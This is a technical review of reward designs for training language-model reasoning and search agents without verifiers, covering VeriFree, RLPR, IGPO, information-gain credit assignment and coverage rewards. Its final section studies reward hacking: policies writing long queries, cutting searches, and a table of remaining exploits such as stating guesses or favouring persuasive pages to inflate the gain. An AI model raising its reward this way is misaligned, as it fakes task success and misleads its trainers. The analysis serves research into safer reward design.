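*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, a method for training models on subjects such as law and biology, where a program can't easily check a freely worded answer. The usual approach is to have a *verifier*, a second model, judge whether an answer matches the reference. VeriFree instead appends the reference answer to the policy's reasoning and uses the probability of that answer as the reward.

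If only one string counts as correct, VeriFree's reward has the same average as exact match. Suppose that, after a given piece of reasoning, the policy would write the reference answer 30% of the time. Exact match gives a reward of 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree always gives 0.3. Training has the same goal but less noise, because the reward doesn't depend on which answer the policy happens to write.

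A log-probability reward can favour the less accurate of two policies. Suppose one policy always reaches a probability of 0.5 for the correct answer, and another reaches 0.95 half the time and 0.15 the other half. The second answers 55% of questions correctly and the first 50%, but the average log-probability is −0.97 for the second and −0.69 for the first. Rewards such as IGPO's, which add up changes in log-probability, have the same bias towards avoiding very low probabilities.

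Log probabilities are more useful than raw probabilities on hard questions and long answers. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that VeriFree's reward produces no learning if the policy starts with almost no chance of reaching the answer. Long answers cause the same problem, since fifty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.00001.

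VeriFree also trains the policy to write the reference answer, and weights this training by the answer's probability given the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues explain the weighting with the example of a model whose reasoning leads to 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. Two earlier methods train on the answer at full weight, which teaches the model to write 6 after reasoning that leads to 7. IGPO avoids this problem because it doesn't train on the reference answer.

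Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions whose answers were shorter than seven tokens. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Model | Before training (%) | With a verifier (%) | VeriFree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

Yu, Ji and colleagues got weaker results from VeriFree. On Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 49.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for training with a rule-based check of the answer and 53.6% for their own method, RLPR, which uses the average token probability. When they replaced this average with the product of the token probabilities, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. VeriFree limits this problem by leaving out long answers.

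RLPR also uses a reward close to information gain. It takes the answer's score after the reasoning, subtracts its score without any reasoning, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Without this adjustment, accuracy fell by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. The subtracted score is the same for every attempt at a question, so it would cancel in any method that compares each attempt's reward with the group's mean. The benefit there would have to come from the limit at zero, which gives the same reward of zero to all reasoning that lowers the answer's probability.

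Later researchers mostly kept the idea but changed the form of the score. *GeneralThinker* (2026) introduces the log-probability of the reference answer because a verifier's right-or-wrong reward gives too little detail. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, concludes that VeriFree avoids the false positives of verifier models but has the false negatives of exact match. The review also finds that the same method gets different scores in papers that use different graders, which may explain part of the disagreement about VeriFree.

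### Wording and format

Zhou and colleagues' equality with exact match holds only when a question has one correct string, but "8/5" and "1.6" are the same number. To measure the effect, they used a stronger model to collect equivalent correct answers to 12,000 mathematics problems and trained a 1.7B model with and without them. The additional answers improved accuracy only slightly. Mathematical answers vary less in wording than names or descriptions do, so relying on a single reference answer could reduce accuracy more on questions with those kinds of answers.

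When the training data list several accepted answers, a program has to combine their scores. Liang and colleagues average the log-probabilities, TIPS adds the probabilities, and *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the highest score. These methods can disagree about whether a document helped. Suppose a document moves the probability of "Einstein" from 0.2 to 0.7 and that of "Albert Einstein" from 0.2 to 0.02. Ignoring division by length, the average log-probability falls from about -1.61 to -2.13, while the summed probability rises from 0.4 to 0.72 and the highest score also rises.

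| Combination | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|
| Sum of the probabilities | 0.59 |
| Highest probability | 1.25 |
| Average of the log-probabilities | −0.52 |

The sum is the right measure if the two strings express the same answer, because it counts only probability that came from other answers. The highest probability counts the shift from one wording to the other as new information. The average penalizes the document for making one wording unlikely, even though the correct answer became more probable overall.

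The point where the program inserts the reference answer can also cause errors. The last character of a format tag and the first character of the answer may form a single token. If the program cuts the text between them, it scores a token sequence that the model would not normally write. Zhou and colleagues cut one character earlier, before the tag's closing bracket, where the two can't merge. Training was unstable when they cut after the tag.

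The prompt template can also affect accuracy. Yu, Ji and colleagues trained a 3B model with VeriFree and RLPR, using three templates. VeriFree's average accuracy at step 400 was 8 points lower with one of them, while RLPR's varied little. The template that lowered accuracy was VeriFree's own, even though it had worked better than RLPR's in the researchers' 7B experiment.

### False and conflicting documents

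Suppose the answers are again yes and no equally often, the scoring model starts at 0.5 for each, and documents support the correct answer 90% of the time. The average gain also depends on how much weight the model gives a document, as reflected in the probability it assigns to the supported answer after reading.

| Probability of the supported answer | Average gain (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignores the document) | 0.00 |
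| 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.22 |
| 0.999 | 0.00 |

A model that trusts the documents far too much gives the same average reward as one that ignores them, because its rare large losses cancel its many small gains. If the documents were right only 70% of the time and the model assigned a probability of 0.95 to the answer they supported, the average gain would be −0.24 nats, even though the documents contain 0.08 nats of information. The reward would then discourage the agent from searching for somewhat useful evidence.

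A scoring model with strong prior knowledge can still rank searches even if documents change its probabilities only slightly, as long as better documents raise the probability of the correct answer more. For example, if the model assigns almost all probability to an outdated answer, an accurate document may raise the probability of the correct one only from 1% to 3%. The agent would still answer incorrectly, but the gain is 1.10 nats.

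When documents conflict, the gain from a single search can be a poor measure of its value. An agent that has found the right answer may sensibly check it against a second source. If the second source is wrong, the right answer becomes less probable and the check gets a negative gain. If the first source was wrong and the second corrects it, the check gets a large positive gain. The agent did the same thing in both cases, so only the average gain over many checks reflects the value of checking.

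Neither Liang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested their rewards with deliberately false documents. Liang and colleagues used a fixed copy of Wikipedia, where false pages should be rare, so their results don't show how the gain behaves on less reliable sources. Wang and colleagues trained on the live web, but they did not separate true pages from false ones in their results.

### Errors in the reference answer

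Even a perfect scoring model gives the wrong reward if the reference answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a HotpotQA question about who wrote *Childhood*. The reference answer is Leo Tolstoy, but several authors have used the title. The agent searched for "author of Childhood book", and the results included works by Nathalie Sarraute, Tolstoy and Markus Natten. It answered Sarraute, which is defensible, and received an F1 of zero.

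The search had a gain of −0.81, meaning the typical token probability of Tolstoy's name fell to 44% of its earlier value. Wang and colleagues describe this as a penalty for a correct answer other than the recorded one. But the agent didn't choose Sarraute until the next turn, after the program had scored the search, so the penalty fell on a reasonable query whose results included the reference answer. The other authors in the list made Tolstoy less likely, as they should for a reader who knows only the title.

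Such questions can do more damage under IGPO than under GRPO. If every attempt answers Sarraute, all outcome rewards are zero and the question gives GRPO no training signal. IGPO can still learn from a question that every attempt fails, which is useful when the reference answer is right. Here, though, it ranks the searches by how strongly their results point to Tolstoy, so it rewards searches that support the wrong answer.

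IGPO did worse than GRPO on 3.6% of test questions, ranging from 2.2% on Natural Questions to 5.2% on TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues blame defective training data for most of these cases and conclude that the algorithm itself is sound. They say that ambiguous questions were frequent in the training set, but they give no count and did not retrain without such questions.

The 3.6% is also hard to interpret. On MuSiQue, the paper reports that IGPO was better on 71.2% of questions and worse on 3.4%. The average scores imply that the improved questions gained at most 23 F1 points each on average, while a change from a wrong answer to a right one is worth 100. Either most of the improvements were small changes in partial matches or the counts are inaccurate. The 3.6% also doesn't measure how many searches received the wrong reward during training.

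Reference answers can also go out of date. Wang and colleagues' agents search the live web but train on question sets from 2017 to 2020. If a question asks who currently holds an office, a search that finds the current holder can lower the probability of the recorded answer. Liang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by searching a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018.

### Choosing the scoring model

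The choice of scoring model changes which of these errors matter most.

| Source of the score | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | IGPO, IG-Search | Its errors and memorized answers change during training |
| A frozen copy of the policy | *CIGPO* | It doesn't improve as the policy learns to read evidence |
| A larger teacher | Li and colleagues | It may already know answers that the policy has to look up |
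| An answer generated from the evidence | DAC | It needs extra text generation and a reliable check |

The policy's own probabilities are a reasonable measure of which documents are useful to it, and they take almost no compute. But training changes those probabilities, so the policy can raise its score without finding better evidence. Scoring with a frozen copy of the policy removes that risk. A teacher model may read documents more accurately, but that doesn't always make it a better source of rewards. When a model from another family provided the scores, TIPS did worse than training without an information-gain reward.

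Yu, Ji and colleagues measured how well answer probabilities separate right from wrong responses. People judged eight responses to each of 50 mathematical and 50 general questions. The researchers calculated how often a score ranked a correct response above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On general questions, a rule-based check reached 0.61 and a trained verifier 0.69, while *Checking the Checkers* puts RLPR's probability score at about 0.90. Even a scoring model with 0.5 billion parameters beat the trained verifier on both kinds of question.

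This is good evidence that small models can judge finished reasoning, but judging a search is probably harder. Reasoning usually ends with an answer, so the scoring model mainly has to check whether that answer matches the reference. After an early search, there is no conclusion to check yet. The test also measured only how the model ranked responses to the same question, so its probabilities could still be too high or too low.

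DAC, the method of *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, instead grades the answer or abstention that a generator writes after each search. The evidence scores 1 if the generator attempts an answer and either a document contains the reference answer or the generated answer matches it, and 0 otherwise. The search's reward is the change in this score from the previous turn. The searches about *Childhood* and the Eiffel Tower would both earn 1 if the generator attempted an answer, because their results contain the reference answers. But a page that mentions 1889 for an unrelated reason would also pass the text check, and a document that only leads to the next search would earn nothing.

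DAC adds unrelated documents to some of the generator's training evidence to make the generator less sensitive to irrelevant text. Agents trained with DAC averaged 42.3% exact match with Qwen2.5-7B and 47.2% with Qwen3-8B. Search-R1, which learns from the outcome alone, reached 39.6% and 45.6%, and a retrained version of TIPS reached 38.2% and 40.9%. DAC also separates searching from answering and trains the two with different rewards, so these results don't show that graded answers are more accurate than probabilities. When the searcher's reward ignored the generator's decision to abstain and used only the text check, searches improved quickly, but the generator's accuracy on successful searches hardly rose.

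Checks of generated answers have their own error rates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive corrections for graders that accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. If these happen with probabilities a and b, a reward r of 0 or 1 has the correct average after the adjustment

(r − a) / (1 − a − b).

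With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, an accepted answer counts as 1.5 and a rejected one as −0.17. Plain GRPO would undo this adjustment, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes any fixed shift and scale. The adjustment also assumes that errors are random. A wrong reference answer skews the scores of every attempt at the question in the same way, so more attempts don't average the error out.

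## Which search deserves the credit

Information gain can assign *spurious credit*, rewarding a search that did not help or failing to reward one that did, even if the scoring model's probabilities are perfectly accurate. A document's gain depends on what the agent has already read, so the same document can earn a large reward in one trajectory and none in another.

### Two documents in two orders

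Suppose a question asks where the band that made an album was formed, and the agent considers four cities equally likely. Document A names the band, which the agent has never heard of. Document B lists four bands, one from each city, with their cities. Neither document helps by itself, because the agent needs A to identify the band and B to find its city. Together they raise the probability of the correct city from 0.25 to 1, a gain of ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Whichever document the agent reads second gets credit for the whole gain.

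The opposite happens if each document states the city outright. The document that the agent reads first then earns 1.39 nats, and the other earns nothing. In terms of mutual information,

I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; B | A) = I(Y; B) + I(Y; A | B).

The total is the same in both orders, but each document's share can differ.

The *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced to divide the proceeds of cooperation, averages a document's gain over all possible orders. If v is the log-probability of the correct answer given a set of documents, the Shapley value of A is

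½ [v(A) − v(no documents)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)].

The table compares it with the step-by-step gain and with the method of Zhu and colleagues, which removes one turn from the finished trajectory. All values are in nats.

| Documents | Gain of the one read first | Gain of the one read second | Loss from removing either one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful only together | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
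| Either is enough | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

The step-by-step gains and the Shapley values both add up to 1.39. The removal values add up to 2.77 when the agent needs both documents and to zero when either one is enough.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the program has to score every possible set of documents. Nine searches produce 512 sets, compared with ten contexts for the step-by-step gain. A random sample of orders can give an estimate. The Shapley average also includes orders that the agent could hardly have produced. In the Wundt example, the agent needed the psychologist's name before it could search for his father.

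Reinforcement learning instead defines credit as the change in the total reward the agent can expect. Suppose the agent in the band example finds the city in 80% of attempts if its first search returns document A, in 10% if that search fails, and in 45% overall. Finding A raises the expected total gain from 0.45 × 1.39 = 0.62 nats to 0.80 × 1.39 = 1.11. The search that finds A therefore gets 0.49 nats of credit, even though its own gain was zero. The search that then finds B raises the total from 1.11 to 1.39 and gets 0.28.

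IGPO estimates the expected total gain from each turn onward by adding the gains of later turns to that turn's own gain. This sum averages out to the expected total over many attempts, but in a single trajectory every search gets credit for later discoveries, even if it contributed nothing.

### A detour and a possible bridge

A *bridge document* does not contain the answer, but the agent needs it to find the document that does. Gains alone can make bridge documents hard to recognize, as in Wang and colleagues' question about the birthday of Augusta Marie's mother. Judged on its own gain, the opening search gets a penalty. Without normalization, the undiscounted sum of the three gains is

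−0.39 + 0.45 + 0.78 = 0.84.

The sum stays positive for any discount factor above 0.48. *CIGPO* gives each turn only its own gain, so later gains would not offset the search's loss.

Wang and colleagues call the opening retrieval erroneous, which seems too harsh. The short biography it returned was accurate and about the right person, and a biography of a noblewoman often names her parents. The stock thought that there is enough information to answer may have caused the loss, because the most prominent birthday in the context at that point was the daughter's. They did not test this explanation.

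The biography was probably not a bridge document either. The agent's next query asked for Augusta Marie's parents and used only the name in the question, so the agent could have written that query at the start. The bridge was the next document, which named the mother as Duchess Marie Elisabeth of Saxony and let the agent search for her. That document had a gain of 0.45, although the passage Wang and colleagues print does not give the mother's birthday.

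The opening search therefore looks unnecessary but harmless. Its own gain of −0.39 would penalize it, while the sum of 0.84 would reward it for discoveries that probably did not depend on it. To test this directly, one could run the agent many times from the question, with and without the biography in its context, and compare how often it finds the mother's birthday.

Wang and colleagues' other example more likely contains a search that was penalized even though a later search depended on it. The agent searched for the release dates of *College Lovers* and *The Dixie Flyer*, with a gain of −0.80, and later for the birth years of the films' directors, with a gain of 0.42. Wang and colleagues count only the search for birth years as a correct retrieval. But the question does not name the directors, so the agent must have taken their names from the release-date results or from memory. If it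 took them from the results, the search with the largest loss supplied the names that the later search needed. Adding the later gain to that search's score would still leave it at −0.38.

Two chosen examples cannot show how common such errors are, although the results of *Bridge Evidence* suggest that they matter.

### Large gains on easy questions

Another way to test the gain is to check whether successful trajectories have more of it. The full figures from *CIGPO* are as follows.

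| Outcome | Trajectories | Mean total gain (nats) | Mean number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (F1 above 0.5) | 1,811 | 4.06 | 1.5 |
| Partly correct | 390 | 3.28 | 1.4 |
| Wrong, valid format | 1,251 | 2.10 | 1.3 |
| Broken format | 520 | 2.97 | 2.0 |

Among trajectories with a valid format, better answers have higher gains, but the easier questions that the paper warns about could produce this pattern by themselves. Suppose half the questions are easy and give a total gain of 5 nats in every attempt, while the other half are hard and give 1 nat. If the agent answers 80% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones correctly, the average gain is 3.9 nats for correct answers and 1.9 for wrong ones. These hypothetical averages are close to the measured 4.06 and 2.10, even though successful and failed attempts at the same question have the same gain in this example.

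Difficulty can also hide a real relationship, because questions whose answers the scoring model already knows tend to combine correct answers with small gains.

This matters for training because GRPO compares attempts at the same question, so differences in gain between easy and hard questions cancel. The useful test is whether attempts with larger gains succeed more often on the same question. The data behind the table might allow a rough version of this test. They come from four stages of training, each tested on the same 1,000 questions, so some questions probably have both correct and wrong answers. But the agent changed between stages, so several attempts per question from one stage would be better. The same caution about comparing different questions applies to Li and colleagues' finding that a positive gain on the first search usually preceded a correct answer.

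Trajectories with a broken format had a higher total gain than wrong answers in a valid format, which seems to come from reading more passages rather than better ones. Dividing the averages in the table gives about 1.5 nats per turn for the broken format and about 1.6 for the wrong answers. The paper suggests excluding malformed turns when normalizing the gains.

### Rewarding the evidence a question requires

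A training program can reward bridge documents directly if somebody has recorded which documents a question requires. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built 14,000 training questions with such records for *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. They started from pairs of entities that appear in the same Wikipedia sentence and have a known relation in Wikidata, then combined these relations into questions of up to four steps. Each step is a subquestion, recorded with its answer, its supporting passages and the earlier answers it depends on.

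They compared three rewards based on the retrieved text. The last two columns of the table apply them to the band example, in which document A answers the first subquestion and document B the second.

| Reward | What it measures | A read first | B read first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of subquestions whose passages the agent has retrieved | A 0.5, B 0.5 | B 0.5, A 0.5 |
| Coverage with dependencies | The same share, but a subquestion counts only if its prerequisites count | A 0.5, B 0.5 | B 0, A 1 |
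| Answer matching | Whether any retrieved document contains the reference answer | A 0, B 1 | B 1, A 0 |

Coverage divides the credit equally in both orders, as the Shapley value does. Answer matching never credits the bridge document. The reward for a search is only the increase over the highest score so far, so finding the same passage again adds nothing.

One of their questions asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. The agent's first search returned a passage identifying the monarch as Naratheinkha and another placing King Narathu in the Pagan dynasty. It did not return the passage identifying Narathu as Naratheinkha's father. Coverage gives this search 0.67 because it answered two of the three subquestions. Coverage with dependencies gives 0.33 because the dynasty doesn't count until the agent has found that Narathu was the father.

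Huang and colleagues added each reward to training in two ways. The trajectory-wide version adds 0.25 times the reward's total to the outcome reward, so all of the policy's tokens share the credit. The local version leaves the outcome reward unchanged. It compares each search's reward with the rewards of searches at the same step in other attempts at the question, and adds the normalized difference only to the tokens of that search's query.

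They trained Qwen3-4B with five attempts per question and tested it on 3,197 questions from seven sets. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Training | Multi-hop | Single-hop | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 46.26 | 56.65 | 51.25 |
| Coverage, whole trajectory | 48.40 | 57.22 | 52.64 |
| Coverage with dependencies, whole trajectory | 48.05 | 57.99 | 52.82 |
| Answer matching, whole trajectory | 48.38 | 57.28 | 52.66 |
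| Coverage, query only | 51.07 | 57.88 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with dependencies, query only | 49.37 | 56.84 | 52.96 |
| Answer matching, query only | 49.33 | 58.03 | 53.51 |
| Coverage, query only, shuffled | 47.34 | 57.49 | 52.22 |
| Answer matching, query only, shuffled | 44.58 | 56.68 | 50.39 |

All three rewards helped in both versions, and local coverage helped most. Huang and colleagues conclude that dependencies help when the reward covers the whole trajectory and hurt when it covers only the query. The evidence for this is thin, because the whole-trajectory scores differ by only 0.18 points and they report no repeated training runs. The two kinds of coverage differed in only 310 of 7,680 sampled training trajectories, so the 1.38-point gap between the local versions is surprisingly large and may be partly due to chance.

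The local and trajectory-wide versions also differ in the size of their updates, a difference the paper lists as a question for further work. Some of local credit's advantage could therefore come from a stronger training signal.

The shuffled runs test more directly whether the placement of credit matters. They computed the local credits as usual, then swapped them at random between attempts at the same question and search step. The total credit was unchanged, but much of it went to the wrong queries. F1 fell by 2.12 points for coverage and 3.12 for answer matching, mostly on multi-hop questions. Shuffled answer matching did worse than outcome-only training, but shuffled coverage still beat it by about a point. This may be because a random shuffle leaves one credit in place on average, which is at least a fifth of the credits with five or fewer attempts.

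Another pair of tests asked whether local credit mainly helps when all attempts have the same outcome reward.

| Questions where the local credit applied | Coverage | Answer matching |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54.34 | 53.51 |
| Only those with different outcomes | 54.02 | 52.07 |
| Only those with tied outcomes | 52.07 | 51.32 |

Most of the benefit came from questions whose attempts already had different outcomes. This weakens a common argument for rewarding single searches, which is that such rewards provide a signal when every attempt fails. Attempts with tied outcomes often found the same amount of evidence too. In a sample of 768 groups, 332 had tied outcomes, and the attempts differed in total coverage with dependencies in only 63 of these and in answer matching in only 49. The restrictions also reduced the total credit, so they do not isolate the effect of ties.

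Huang and colleagues then examined what the agent had learned from local coverage, using another 1,200 questions with annotated evidence. Average coverage rose from 27.5% with the outcome reward alone to 32.0%, while the number of searches hardly changed (2.45 to 2.55 per question). At the same level of coverage, the two agents had similar F1 scores, so the agent apparently learned to find more evidence but not to use it better. Some of these questions shared evidence with the training set, so the increase may be smaller on unfamiliar topics.

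One of these questions also shows how coverage can reward an unnecessary search. The agent had to name the institution of a historian who studies history and visual media. Its first search returned both his name, Robert Rosenstone, and the answer, the California Institute of Technology. A further search still raised coverage from 0.5 to 1 because it found the annotated career passage.

None of the 13 training conditions used the probability of the reference answer. The experiment therefore supports crediting the right search, but it does not show whether gains in that probability identify the right search as well as annotated evidence does.

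### Other ways to recognize useful searches

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, also reward coverage, but they measure it by the similarity between retrieved and required documents. They call this reward "information gain", although it involves no probabilities. The program compares documents by their word counts, with more weight on rare words, and computes

gain = average over required documents of max(0, similarity now − highest earlier similarity).

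The reward for a search is its information gain minus the share of returned documents that the agent has already seen. Suppose a question has two required documents. The first search returns text with similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 to them, so its gain is 0.45. The next search has similarities of 0.3 and 0.7. Only the second improves on the first search, so the gain is (0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.30. If one of the three documents it returns is a repeat, the penalty is 0.33 and the net reward is −0.03, even though the search found most of the missing evidence.

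Wang, Zheng and colleagues annotated MuSiQue extensively, using GPT-4o to add answers to its subquestions and write search queries for them. They kept about 60,000 queries that worked in at least half of the search engines they tried. Agents also earn a reward at the end of a trajectory for queries that share words with these.

A 3B base model trained this way averaged 29.4% exact match on four multi-hop test sets, compared with 19.4% for Search-R1. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the published Search-R1 models but trained their own on new data built from MuSiQue, one of the four test sets.

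*PROGRESS* (Paul, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) scores the queries instead of the documents. A 72-billion-parameter model lists the searches that a question needs, then judges which of the agent's queries match one of them in meaning and level of detail. The reward is an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's queries that match with the share of listed searches that the agent covered. If the model lists two searches and the agent makes four queries, two of which each match a different listed search, the shares are 0.5 and 1, so the reward is 0.67. *PROGRESS* multiplies this by 0.2 and adds it to the reward for the whole trajectory.

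For example, one question asks for the record label of the performer of "Sanctuary". Search-R1 searched for the whole question twice. The agent trained with the new reward first searched for the performer, then for the record label of Dave Douglas. Under this reward, a query for a bridge document can earn as much as any other query, including one that returns nothing useful.

With this reward, a 3B agent retrieved a passage containing the reference answer for 45.0% of multi-hop questions, up from 38.7%. Exact match rose only from 28.6% to 30.2%, so answers improved less than retrieval, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

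*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* avoids annotated evidence by comparing attempts at the same question. The agent writes down facts after each search, and the program groups facts with the same meaning. If N attempts recorded a fact and S of them succeeded, the fact's utility is

(S + 0.5) / (N + 1) − the group's success rate.

Suppose two of five attempts succeed. A fact recorded by both successful attempts and one failed attempt has a utility of 0.625 − 0.4 = +0.225. A fact that all five recorded has a utility of only 0.017, even if the question can't be answered without it. When every attempt fails, all facts have positive utilities, and the rarest have the highest. A fact that only one attempt recorded then has a utility of 0.25. The formula also credits irrelevant facts that happen to accompany success, for instance because more thorough attempts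 record more of everything.

The method gives 20% of the reward for a recorded fact to the search that found it. Without this transfer, a 7B model's average exact match fell from 51.2% to 45.4%, and its score on multi-hop questions fell from 45.8% to 38.7%. Without any reward for facts, the average fell to 40.5%. This is further evidence that searches should receive credit for what they make possible later. But this agent keeps its recorded facts instead of its full search history, so it may depend more on recording them well.

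These rewards differ in the information they need and in how they handle bridge documents.

| Reward | Needed besides the reference answer | Credit for a bridge document | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise gain | Scoring model | Only if it changes the answer's probability, or through later gains | Credit depends on the order of reading |
| Answer matching | Nothing | None | Credits irrelevant passages that contain the answer |
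| Coverage (Huang and colleagues) | Subquestions and their passages | Yes | Ignores other passages with the same fact |
| Document similarity (Wang, Zheng and colleagues) | Required documents and reference queries | Yes | Credits similar wording without the required fact |
| Query matching (Paul and colleagues) | A larger model to list and judge queries | Yes, shared by the whole trajectory | Ignores what the search returned |
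| Fact utility | Several attempts and a way to group facts | If attempts that found it succeeded more often | Credits facts that merely accompany success |

Rewards based on coverage or document similarity avoid the scoring model's errors. A required passage earns the same reward whether or not the policy already knows the answer, and distracting dates in the passage don't turn the reward into a penalty. But these rewards depend on a list of evidence that may be incomplete or favor one way of solving the question. Wang and colleagues criticize *StepSearch* for this and note the cost of its annotation. Huang and colleagues reduce the cost by generating questions from a database, but all their questions begin with "What is the name of". Questions from real users don't come with a database path to the answer, so someone would have to identify the required evidence for each one.

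## How a policy can raise the gain without finding evidence

Scoring errors and misplaced credit can affect any policy, even an untrained one. Training can make them worse because it leads the policy to produce more of whatever earned a high reward, including text that raised the score for the wrong reason. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

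### When two rewards can come apart

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward, which training maximizes, with a true reward, which the designer cares about. Let J₁(π) be the average proxy reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

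Changing the policy from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. For a search agent, the proxy could be the average information gain, and the true reward could be the share of questions it answers correctly.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always cleans the same rooms, but not if it can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 per day. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten earns an average proxy reward of only 0.9, though its true value is 1.9 points per day instead of 1.

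Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If policies can act at random and neither reward is the same for every policy, the two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. The proof is simplest for policies that choose at random once, at the start, between the best and the worst behaviour. Suppose some other policy scores the same as a 60% chance of the best behaviour, and otherwise the worst, under one reward, and the same as a 70% chance under the other. A policy with a 65% chance then scores higher than that policy under the first reward and lower under the second.

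The gain and the share of correct answers don't rank all policies identically, so the pair is hackable, though training won't necessarily find a hack. Skalse and colleagues cite an experimental study of hand-written proxies in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

### Why small scoring errors grow

Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The optimal policy then multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). Suppose also that an ordinary search earns 1 nat, and that one search in a thousand contains a trick that earns 3 nats because of a scoring error. The table shows how common the trick becomes at the optimum.

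| Strength of the penalty, β | Searches with the trick | Average scoring error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | 0.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 44% | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 1.91 |

A check of the untrained policy's searches would hardly detect an average error of 0.002 nats. The error grows because training selects for it, and most of the growth happens within a narrow range of β. Skalse and colleagues describe a similarly sudden change in earlier experiments, where the true and proxy rewards both rose at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

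Liang et al. and Wang et al. both set the weight of this penalty to 0.001, which on its own would let the policy drift almost anywhere. But both rescale the gains before the update, and training may stop long before it reaches the optimum. The policy also has to try a trick before training can reinforce it. With 512 attempts per step, as in IGPO, a trick that appears once in a thousand attempts would turn up at least once every two steps on average.

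### Longer queries

Liang and colleagues report two kinds of hacking in versions of IG-Search that lacked a safeguard. In the first, the policy wrote abnormally long queries because every token of a query received the full bonus. In the single-search Wundt example, the gain of 1.72 gives a bonus of 0.52, so the total would be 3.1 for a six-token query and 15.5 for a thirty-token query. Average exact match for this version was 0.408, compared with 0.430 for the full method and 0.403 without any gain reward. The full method divides the bonus among the tokens, which keeps the total at 0.52 for any length.

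The larger total doesn't fully explain the long queries. Suppose the policy is equally likely to end a query after six tokens or to continue, and the gain is the same either way. The update reinforces ending half the time and continuing half the time, by equal amounts, so the two effects cancel on average. Longer queries would be favoured only if they also tended to have higher gains. Removing the division also multiplies the total weight of the gain several times over, and Liang and colleagues found that too large a weight reduces accuracy. The lower score may therefore come partly from the larger weight. (The division itself slightly favours short queries when the gain is positive, because each of their tokens gets a larger share.)

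### Fewer searches

The second kind of hacking appeared when negative gains counted in full. For about 30 training steps, the policy searched as often as it did under the full method. Searches then fell steadily towards 1.0 per attempt, while under the full method they settled at about 1.85. Average exact match dropped to 0.391, which was worse than with no gain reward at all.

The number of searches per attempt approached one, although Liang and colleagues describe the policy as learning to stop searching altogether. This may be because, early in training, they measured a clearly positive average gain only for the first search of an attempt. Further searches brought no reward on average and risked a loss.

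Fewer follow-up searches may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy. Compared with training without a gain reward, exact match was 1.1 points lower on single-hop questions and 1.3 points lower on multi-hop questions, even though follow-up searches should matter much more for multi-hop questions. Liang and colleagues also suggest that a few large losses dominated some of the updates.

IG-Search multiplies negative gains by 0.1, so the penalty for a gain of −1 is 0.03 instead of 0.3. Ignoring negative gains entirely worked less well. But with losses scaled down, a search that is equally likely to gain or lose 1 nat has an average gain of 0.45 instead of zero. A policy could therefore raise its reward by making extra searches with erratic results, much as an agent can by repeating a cycle when losses don't count. This does not seem to have happened in IG-Search, whose agents used fewer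 than two of the five searches they were allowed.

### Exploits that remain possible

A policy might raise the gain in four other ways, none of which Liang and colleagues or Wang and colleagues report directly testing. The table also includes the method of Wang, Wang and colleagues, which scores only the question and the retrieved documents.

| Exploit | IGPO | IG-Search | Scoring documents only |
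|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a guess in a thought | Possible | Blocked, because both contexts contain the thought | Blocked |
| Naming an answer in a summary | No separate summaries | Possible | Blocked |
| Making the answer less probable before a search | Loss in one turn offsets the gain in the next | Possible | Possible only by changing the scoring model |
| Preferring persuasive pages | Possible | Possible | Possible |

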